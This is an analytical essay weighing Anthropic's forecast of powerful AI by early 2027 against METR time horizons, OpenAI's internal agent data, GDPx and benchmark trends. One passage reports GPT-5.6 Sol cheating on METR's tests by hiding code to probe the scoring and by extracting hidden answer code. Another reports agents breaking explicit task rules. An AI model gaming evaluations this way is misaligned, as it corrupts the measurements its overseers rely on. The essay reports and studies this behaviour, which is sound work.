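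The June milestone was for agents to complete most tasks that take two weeks, which is 80 working hours, or 160 on METR's scale. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), counted a month of work as 167 hours. Extrapolating the trend at the time, it projected that the horizon would exceed one month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The milestone timeline therefore requires nearly the same capability two to five years sooner.

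The table below takes 16 hours in March 2026 as its starting point and continues each published trend.

| Doubling time | December 2026 | March 2027 | June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 39 hours | 52 hours | 71 hours |
| 4 months | 76 hours | 128 hours | 215 hours |
| 89 days | 136 hours | 275 hours | 560 hours |

None of the three trends reaches 160 hours by December 2026. AI reaches it in early January 2027 if task length doubles every 89 days, in April 2027 if it doubles every four months, and in early 2028 if it doubles every seven months. On the four-month trend, AI would meet the June 2026 milestone about ten months late, a month after powerful AI was supposed to exist. In March 2027, it would succeed half the time at company tasks that take an engineer about eight working days.

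The September milestone is much further off. It required AI to complete most tasks that take "many months", and even three months of work is about 500 hours, or 1,000 on METR's scale. The 89-day trend reaches that in late summer 2027 and the four-month trend in March 2028. The milestone also required AI to complete 90% of tasks that take a few weeks. On the curve described above, Mythos Preview had a 90% success rate only for tasks of just under two hours. If "a few weeks" means three, that length has to grow about 135-fold, which would take until late 2027 on the 89-day trend and summer 2028 on the four-month trend. These dates assume the curve keeps its shape, but reliability on long tasks would have to improve remarkably to bring them into 2026.

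METR gave 16 hours as a minimum, so the starting point could be too low. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 32 hours, every figure in the table would double, and the four-month trend would reach the June milestone in December 2026, still six months late. To meet the milestone by June, AI would have needed a horizon of about 95 hours in March, six times METR's minimum, and then three months of growth at the four-month rate.

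All these extrapolations would also be too low if growth were faster than exponential. METR's test for this favoured a plain exponential, but it covered only models released up to March 2025, so it can't show whether growth sped up once AI began to contribute heavily to its own development.

### Why the measurement fails at the top

METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. Finding a model's limit requires both tasks it can do and tasks it can't. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people 8 hours or longer, though that is more than twice as many as in the earlier set. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little to set an upper bound on its ability. David Rein of METR said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

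Marcus replied that METR's tasks would still have plenty of room to measure further progress if METR required 80% success. That is a fair point, because the 80% horizon is 4 hours, a length at which METR has more tasks and can measure better. That horizon has also passed Greenblatt's year-end forecast of 3 hours, so imprecise measurements near the top of METR's range don't fully explain the faster progress. But the June and September milestones concern tasks that take weeks and months, and a good measurement at 4 hours doesn't show how often AI completes those.

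Longer tasks are expensive to test properly. If four engineers each attempt a 160-hour task, METR has to pay for 640 hours of work to measure how long that one task takes humans. Thirty such tasks would take roughly ten person-years, and some attempts would fail. Anyone who extends the scale to weeks or months will probably have to rely more on expert estimates.

Errors in the human times already affect the results. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data at the end of November, treating the length of each task as uncertain. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, which is reassuring for the extrapolation, but the horizons themselves were less certain. If METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people typically differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Mythos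 Preview's 16-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%, because a task that many people fail is harder than the times of successful attempts suggest.

Even 37 hours would not have met the June milestone. If task length doubles every four months, a factor of 2.3 moves every milestone nearly five months earlier or later, so on the most favourable reading AI would reach 160 hours around the end of November 2026. One possible bias could also affect the estimated speed of growth. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical engineer and lead METR to understate recent progress. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

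Cheating by models can have a much larger effect. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same kind of harness. In one case the model hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal information about METR's scoring tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

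METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the first figure puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview. The last figure is nearly seven weeks of full-time work and would have met the June milestone in the month it was due. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

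The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, may understate what a model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success overstates the model's ability, because reading the expected answer isn't the work the task was meant to test. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so a horizon can depend partly on choices unrelated to ability.

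METR concluded from other evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that it would not make fully automated AI research possible. That evidence was benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. A larger problem here is that METR relied partly on the trend. Its judgement is a good reason to reject the 270-hour figure, but it can't serve as independent evidence that progress had stayed on the trend.

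Even before this test, a METR employee suspected in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that colleagues would struggle to create similar software tasks that could measure agents' true horizons through the end of 2026. By February, agents had built web browsers and a compiler for the C programming language, projects that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. The author no longer found it plausible that, after ten more months of fast progress, agents would still fail half the time at tasks that take people 24 hours.

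These projects are good evidence that METR's figures understate what AI can do on very precisely specified work. They are weaker evidence about the June milestone, which is about a random sample of a company's engineering tasks. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. An agent can therefore build a compiler that would take a person months and still fail at a task in an unfamiliar codebase that would take a person an afternoon.

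### METR's November update

METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models on capabilities relevant to speeding up AI research, and warned in the full title that these are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, METR had added tasks it estimated would take people far longer than the original ones. METR had also added open-ended tasks that require judgement, on which models did worse.

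Newsroom America reports that some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but gives no time horizon for any model. Steady exponential growth would be too slow for Anthropic's date, since even the 89-day trend falls behind the milestone timeline by June 2026. The forecast would be back on schedule only if METR found a clear break from the earlier trend and horizons far beyond the range of its old tasks. A horizon of 160 hours in November would only reach the level the timeline set for June. Even if powerful AI arrives as late as the end of June 2027, the timeline calls for about 1,000 hours by November 2026.

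An indirect estimate is much lower. Researchers can compare older models' time horizons with their scores on an index that combines many benchmarks, and use the index to estimate horizons for newer models. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, did this with Anthropic's internal index and estimated 30 to 40 hours for the best available models. Naam's comparison for 80% success works out at roughly 6 to 9 hours, so Todd's figure is probably for 50% success.

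Todd's method assumes that the relationship between the index and task length continues above 16 hours, where METR's earlier tasks could not test it. His figure is also lower than the four-month trend implies for November, which could mean that growth slowed after March or that the index misses some progress on long tasks. If 35 hours is about right, task length must double slightly more than twice to reach the milestone set for June 2026. That would take until June 2027 if it doubles every 89 days, or until August 2027 if it doubles every four months.

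## Do agents do as well on real work as on tests?

Powerful AI would have to do a lot of work that no program can score, such as choosing a research direction, advising a client or deciding that a project has failed. METR scores its tasks automatically, so even a very long time horizon wouldn't show that a model can do this kind of work. Data from inside AI companies and tests with human judges suggest that agents are much worse at it than at METR's tasks, although they are improving.

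METR acknowledged from the start that its tasks differ from real work, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of the differences. Automatic scoring limits the form a solution can take, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents, seldom has to use a limited resource carefully, and is rarely penalized for mistakes. These are reasons to expect a gap between tests and work, but they don't show how large it is, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

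The gap between agents' performance on tests and on real work has been obvious since at least May 2025, when Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, asked why models that could do hour-long tasks about half the time had automated so little. For example, people were still writing their own emails, most of which take less than an hour. But outsiders had no detailed data from real workplaces until September 2026, when OpenAI published figures on its own researchers.

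### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's staff hand tasks to coding agents throughout the day. OpenAI estimates how often the agents succeed by having another AI agent judge the outcome of each task. The company groups tasks by an estimate of how long each would take a person, whereas METR mostly times real people. The September charts leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes and cover everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

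Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) dates the update to 18 November. In it, OpenAI gives these success rates for work that agents did on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 35% of those that involved launching them. A Russian account, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and evaluated. The lowest rate was 25%, for work on code that runs finished models and serves them to users. In Greenblatt's timeline, AI usually succeeds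 at similar work by June 2026.

Even the tasks counted as successes need checking. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. In September, OpenAI reported that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. Some successes in the September report may therefore have depended on a researcher's help, whereas the November figures are for work the agents did alone.

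This distinction also explains how OpenAI could announce in September that it had an "automated research intern", able to do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, which powerful AI would have to do without. When OpenAI's agents worked alone, they still failed at about two-thirds of tasks that would take half a day to a day.

### Naam's case against the METR chart

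The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks these data should replace METR's chart as the main guide to progress. His *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published in November 2026, compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time at OpenAI and Google. He estimates about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after raising the company's own figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. His estimate for Google is about nine minutes, based on a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with Gemini 4 Argon. The Google chart covers only one period, so it doesn't show a trend.

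Naam compares these figures with benchmark horizons for the latest models, estimated much as Todd did but from the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. Among the models METR has tested, a score five points higher has gone with an 80% horizon twice as long. The resulting benchmark horizon is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario is off by a factor of more than 100. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also says its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original ones.

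A forecast could account for a large gap if the gap stayed the same size. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if task length doubles every four months, real work would lag the benchmark by about 20 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. If he is right, extrapolating METR's trend is of very little use for predicting when agents will be able to do a researcher's job.

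How slow the growth looks depends on the success rate, however. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's four percentages, with the middle of each range as the typical task length, gives rough horizons for both months:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth in seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |

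The length of task that agents complete 50% of the time doubled about every five months, not much slower than the four months Anthropic reports for METR's tests, but the length they complete 80% of the time hardly grew. Agents improved more on long tasks than on shorter ones, so their success rate now falls less steeply as tasks get longer. The 80% figures are much less certain because they extend this curve to tasks far shorter than two hours. They are close to Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, since he adjusted the data first. Still, the calculation suggests that the slow growth Naam found is in dependable performance rather than in performance overall.

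Both rows count against Anthropic's date. By OpenAI's figures, agents in October 2026 could do tasks only slightly longer than the 1.5-hour ones that began the milestone timeline a year earlier. If the length of task they can complete with 50% success keeps doubling every five months, they will reach the March 2026 milestone of one-day tasks in about August 2027 and the June milestone of two-week tasks around the end of 2028.

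### How much the company figures understate AI

There are several reasons to think the true gap is smaller than 33-fold. One is that METR and OpenAI may be counting different people's hours. METR times people who are generally skilled, and Naam accepts that an expert in the exact field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates reflect how long its own specialists would take, a task that METR counts as ten hours might count as one hour at OpenAI. In that extreme case, the gap would shrink to about threefold. Counting different people's hours would not explain slower growth, because the difference between specialists and generalists presumably didn't change much between June and October.

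OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, which could bias the trend either way. Researchers increasingly give agents longer and higher-level work, which would hide some of the models' progress. But in OpenAI's September data, the uses that grew notably between January and August included technical help and monitoring training runs. Agents do best on these two kinds of work, so the rise from 23% to 46% may partly reflect easier requests. Nobody can separate these effects without a fixed set of tasks, which is the main advantage of benchmarks over workplace data.

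OpenAI also updated its methods between the two reports, so comparing figures from the September report with figures from the November one is unreliable. The comparison of March with October avoids this problem because both figures come from the November report.

An 80% success rate is also hard to reach on messy data. If one request in ten is impossible, because the researcher described it badly or a tool was broken, the agent has to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On the October curve, this would cut the 80% horizon by almost two-thirds, from 16 minutes to about six, but the 50% horizon by less than a third. Naam corrects for this, but his result depends on how many requests he assumes were impossible. The 50% horizon is therefore a better measure of how fast agents are improving, although the 80% horizon is closer to what an employer would care about.

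Some of the work probably also went to weaker models. METR's chart shows the best public models, while OpenAI's figures cover whatever agents its researchers used. From 7 August, OpenAI allowed its Astra model to run only in higher-security research environments, and some training and experiments moved to other models. It is unclear how much this affected everyday coding. Researchers still used agents freely, with the median researcher using about $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at OpenAI's customer prices.

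These corrections could plausibly account for most of the difference between 16 minutes and several hours. But they cannot put AI on track for the milestone timeline, in which it completes 90% of tasks lasting a few weeks by September 2026. An agent that succeeds at 35% of tasks lasting up to a day is too far behind for a different classifier or a better model to matter much.

Agents can be useful despite their low success rates. In an internal survey reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. An agent that fails half the time is still valuable if a researcher can run several at once and quickly see which ones failed. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four at a time. But this depends on a person recognising failures, which powerful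 AI would have to do itself.

### Professional work outside software

Anthropic's forecast covers more than software, and AI is weaker in many other kinds of remote work. In a January note, METR (2026) reported that time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires viewing and operating a screen. One cause was poor perception. If that ratio still held for a model with a 16-hour software horizon, its horizon for such work would be about 10 to 24 minutes. The ratio comes from older models, and the gap may have narrowed since.

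SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released a broader test called GDPx on 2 November 2026. It covers 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance, law and software engineering, and gives agents up to eight hours per task. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, the tasks are set in realistic working environments. In finance, for example, the agent must find what it needs among thousands of files. SemiAnalysis wants GDPx to replace GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark in which models produce a document in a single attempt.

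Claude Opus 5.5 came first, completing 12% of tasks at an average cost of $51 per task. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon completed 10.9% at about a third of the cost, and GPT-6 Astra completed 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

Some of this is due to the safety filters that companies put on their strongest models to block dangerous requests. SemiAnalysis says these filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra. Without the three fields in which filters interfered (cybersecurity, biology and alignment), Astra comes first. SemiAnalysis also attributes Gemini 4 Carbon's lead in biology to looser filters. But the effect on the overall result must be limited. Even if the filters had cut Opus 5.5 to zero in all three fields, its average in the other eight would be only 16.5%, assuming all 11 fields count equally. The filters also don't explain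 the zeros in law and finance, which were not among the filtered fields.

The choice of tasks is a more serious reason for caution, because GDPx is not a representative sample of office work. SemiAnalysis chose fields where it expects AI to earn the most, and left out government, real estate and insurance. It had the tasks written by 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies. These start-ups had a reason to write tasks that AI could not do, because a test that the best models fail is good advertising for their data. SemiAnalysis also has commercial interests. It sells research on the AI industry, and *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026), published in its paid newsletter, compares competing coding models and predicts which companies will win the market.

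Scores are much higher on Agents' Last Exam, another test of long professional tasks, which covers 55 fields. OpenAI reports a score of 53.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 40.5 for Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol is older than the models at the top of GDPx, yet its score on this test is more than four times as high as their scores on GDPx. The two tests use different tasks and scoring rules, so their results can differ this much without either being wrong, and neither score is the share of a professional's job that AI can do. Changes over time should be more informative. SemiAnalysis plans to update GDPx every three to six months, so the next results may arrive before Anthropic's date passes. For now, models that complete no law tasks do not seem close to doing the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs, which is Greenblatt's third test.

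### Research without a person steering

Research is the work that matters most to the forecast, and its results are often hard to judge. In July 2026, Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do research alone, using a method they call a shadow evaluation. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, describes the method. The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down the main questions their papers answered. Agents then had six days, and thousands of dollars for computing and model use, to answer the same questions and write their own papers. The original researchers reviewed the results. Because the human papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training or found them online.

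The agents did all the engineering, but the reviewers unambiguously rejected both papers. The team spent more than 100 hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course after that. When AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws that the human experts later found, the agents mostly added caveats to their existing findings.

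Other failures were more mundane. Both runs ended with over half the model budget unspent and hours left before the deadline, although the team had encouraged the agents to use up their budgets. The agents also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to request reviews and how long the paper could be. Similarly, GDPx found that models broke at least one task rule in 196 of 200 cybersecurity attempts. Better training or a stricter harness might fix such problems fairly soon. It is less clear what would teach an agent to recognize when a bad first result comes from bad data rather than a bad idea.

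Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on the same question and may have preferred their own approach, but that doesn't explain why the agents left budgets unspent or broke instructions. The test also allowed no human help. A supervisor who spent ten minutes a day with the agents might have told them on the second day to go back to the idea they had dropped. Many of the successes at OpenAI needed this kind of intervention.

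METR found that AI models made modest progress on a research problem with an objective score. In July it tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each further 1% reduction took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. The models started from a record set in March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, made no real progress. GPT-5.5 cut the time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would have cut it by about 4%.

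A computer can time a training run, so the hard part was thinking of something worth trying. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were not very original. He called one from GPT-5.5 clever. People would also have spent most of the money on ideas that failed, but the agents did not yet search as productively as people do. Unlike the older models, though, the newer ones made some progress.

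METR's November update tested judgement more directly. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The results show a weakness, but its size is unclear because Newsroom America does not say how many designs or arguments there were, or how METR decided which ratings were right.

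### Which gaps are closing

Failures on real work can come from unreliability, missing context or poor judgement. At OpenAI, random slips seem to explain only part of the problem. If agents had a one-in-five chance of making a fatal mistake in every 16 minutes of work, they would complete only about 10% of tasks that take nearly three hours, but they completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. So either agents recover from many of their mistakes, or they can do some tasks of almost any length while others are beyond them from the start. Marcus is right that reliability remains a central weakness, but some apparent unreliability may be a lack of the knowledge or judgement that those harder tasks require.

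Agents are becoming more reliable on longer tasks. At OpenAI, their success rate on tasks of four to eight hours nearly tripled in seven months. But progress is much slower toward the reliability an employer would need before leaving an agent unsupervised. The best evidence for this is that the length of task agents can complete 80% of the time has barely changed, though that estimate is uncertain.

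Missing context seems to be the easiest problem to solve, at least inside AI companies. METR's self-contained tasks don't require agents to learn how a company's systems work, as a new employee must. OpenAI's researchers report that agents are now very good at finding faults in the company's own infrastructure. Several teams used to hold sessions to help colleagues with their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also declined. OpenAI has good records and the skills to connect agents to them, which many employers lack. Agents failed almost completely in finance on GDPx, where they had to find information among thousands of files. This suggests that the problem is far from solved elsewhere.

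Judgement is the largest gap, and there are only hints of how fast it is closing. OpenAI's researchers say that agents lack "research taste", and high-level planning is still a minimal share of what agents produce there. The researchers who worked on the first and largest stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers on later training and on safety still credited people with all the ideas they named. One researcher told OpenAI he had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

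METR sees a similar change in how well models design evaluations. It rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful, unless the bar is lower than usefulness. Even if models clear it comfortably by the spring, designing an evaluation is one task in one field. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish, so measured progress in judgement cannot support Anthropic's date the way measured progress in coding does.

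## What do successive Claude models and benchmark scores show?

Progress would have to accelerate suddenly in 2026 to meet Anthropic's date. Benchmarks should show any such acceleration, because they cover far more models and subjects than METR's tasks or OpenAI's internal records. Claude models improved greatly between February 2025 and November 2026, and several of the hardest tests became useless in that time. But the best public models improved at almost the same rate throughout.

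### The Claude models from 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2

Anthropic sells Claude in several classes. Haiku is the smallest and cheapest, while Sonnet and Opus are larger. The most capable class has two names, Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone.

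Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet ten days before it sent its forecast to the government. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) counts Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the first models with impressive skills in coding and tool use. Opus 4 followed in May 2025 with only slightly better benchmark results. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 could handle much longer tasks, with METR time horizons of more than five hours and about twelve hours, respectively. METR tested Mythos Preview in March 2026, but the public got no model of that class until June, when Anthropic launched Fable 5.

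Cheaper models caught up quickly. GDPval-AA v2 is a test of knowledge work scored in points. Vellum, which sells tools for building AI applications, lists scores of 1,723 for Fable 5, 1,824 for July's Opus 5 and 1,853 for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claimed that the new Opus matched Fable 5.1 on most work and cost 40% less to run than Opus 5. One tester used it to migrate 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, work that Anthropic says would have taken a team of engineers weeks.

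Anthropic released its small model Haiku 5.5 on 7 October. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026), gives the model 1,620 points on GDPval-AA v2.1, compared with 735 for Haiku 4.5, and says it costs about 75% less to run. Lower running costs make the "millions of copies" in Amodei's definition of powerful AI more affordable. But the definition also requires a model that outperforms Nobel Prize winners, and Haiku 5.5 is weaker than Anthropic's own mid-sized model.

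Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, is the newest Claude. Its clearest new skill is controlling robots. It scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a simulation of a two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. But Zvi argues in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the model is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and is worth choosing mainly for difficult, complex or long tasks.

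The table below gives each model's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score where Epoch AI has published one. The coding scores are Anthropic's own results on FrontierCode 2.0, as reported in Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*. The reasoning scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI tests. Developers changed tests so often that the coding and reasoning columns have large gaps.

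| Model | Release | ECI | Coding: FrontierCode 2.0 | Reasoning: ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 141.8 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 143.0 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 150.0 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.0 | – | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 157.7 | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | – | – |
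| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 161.6 | – | 30.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | – | 32.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | – | 45.5% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | – | 49.1% | – |

The coding column shows the risk of relying on a single test. Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5.1 by 13 percentage points on FrontierCode 2.0, although Anthropic considers the two about equal on most work. On another coding test, FrontierSWE v2, Opus 5.5 led by only six points. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Opus 5.5 at 62.3%, and the Hindustan Times report lists Fable 5.1 at 56.3%.

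### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI reduces this problem because it draws on dozens of benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed to compare people who sat different exams. In its standard form, the method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI estimates these values together from many models' results on many benchmarks. If one model takes both an old benchmark and a new one, its scores help place both on a common scale. hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that researchers can then score a model from any subset of the benchmarks.

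The index's units are arbitrary. According to Globaia, a website that charts the index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is one-twentieth of the gap between them. Points are not percentages, and a score of 160 does not mean twice the ability of 80. At the recent pace, the best models gain one point about every three and a half weeks.

Small differences between models' scores mean little. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166, so the index doesn't establish whether it or Opus 5 is stronger. The interval for Opus 4.5 was narrower, from 148 to 153. Fable 5's safeguards also made independent testing harder because they pass some requests to the older Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in one composite index, so tests may slightly understate what the model can do.

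A single number also hides differences in what models are good at. Opus 4.5 has the same ECI as GPT-5, but its METR time horizon was almost twice as long. The index is useful for judging the speed of progress but not how much further AI has to go, because nobody has worked out what ECI a system would need to beat Nobel Prize winners in most fields, or whether the scale reaches that far.

### Did progress speed up in 2026?

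Progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. In a September 2026 analysis, it dated the change to the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It calculated that the best models gained 6 points a year without reasoning and have gained 14 points a year with it since September 2024. Epoch AI also notes a similar acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. These accelerations came before Anthropic made its forecast, so for them to be repeated, progress would have to speed up again after March 2025.

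GPT-6 Astra was a good test of the trend that Epoch AI fitted to models released up to June 2026. That trend predicted a score of 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% interval of 162 to 171. Astra began to reach customers that day, and Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) put its score at 167, less than two points above the prediction, or about six weeks ahead of the trend. From GPT-5 to Astra, the best score rose 17 points in almost 13 months, or about 16 points a year.

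Within the reasoning era, the best score rose by about 15 points a year from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and by about 16 points a year from GPT-5.2 Pro to Astra. Each score has an uncertainty interval of several points, so this difference is not evidence of acceleration.

Anthropic's best score rose about twice as fast after Opus 4.5, as the company caught up with a frontier that moved at a steady pace. The score rose at 11 points a year from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, and at 23 from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5. Opus 4.5 was more than four points below the trend for all companies, or nearly four months behind, while Fable 5 was half a point above it. Anthropic also released at least twelve models between February and November 2026, compared with seven in the same months of 2025, so news of a better Claude came more often without faster progress overall.

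Mythos Preview is the best candidate for a real jump. Epoch AI's list has no score for it, but if it was already as capable as Fable 5, which belongs to the same class, it would have scored 162.5 in mid-March 2026. That is about four points above the trend, or three and a half months early, and just inside the 90% interval for the next leading model. The best score would then have risen at almost 30 points a year from December to March, but at only about 10 points a year from March to Astra's release in September. The average speed would be the same as before.

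Unreleased models also matter because Anthropic could fulfil its forecast without releasing anything. If every company keeps its best model private for three months, the real frontier is always three or four points ahead of the public one, but it rises at the same speed. Only a growing delay between internal use and release would hide an acceleration. Zvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5.2 is a variant of a model Anthropic calls Model 3, and that the company already has a Model 4. METR estimates that Model 4 is making Anthropic's AI research about 1.9 times faster. Zvi considers the two models reasonably close in capability, which suggests a modest delay.

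The index also shows roughly how much progress had to accelerate to reach powerful AI by early 2027. In the relationship Naam used, a five-point increase corresponds to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. The milestone timeline has task length growing tenfold between March and June 2026, which would correspond to an increase of about 17 points. The best public score rose by about four points, from 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro to 162.5 for Fable 5. Nobody has tested this relationship on tasks lasting weeks, but it would have to be off by a factor of about four to account for the difference.

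If the trend continues, the best public model in March 2027 will score about 172. That would be a large improvement over GPT-5 in nineteen months, the same size as the improvement from GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) to GPT-5. Powerful AI could still arrive by early 2027 on this trend if another improvement of that size is enough, but the poor results on real work make that hard to believe.

### How quickly models exhausted the tests

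SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of coding. It gives a model a real problem from an open-source project and runs automatic tests to check the fix. In February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty tests that reject correct solutions (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

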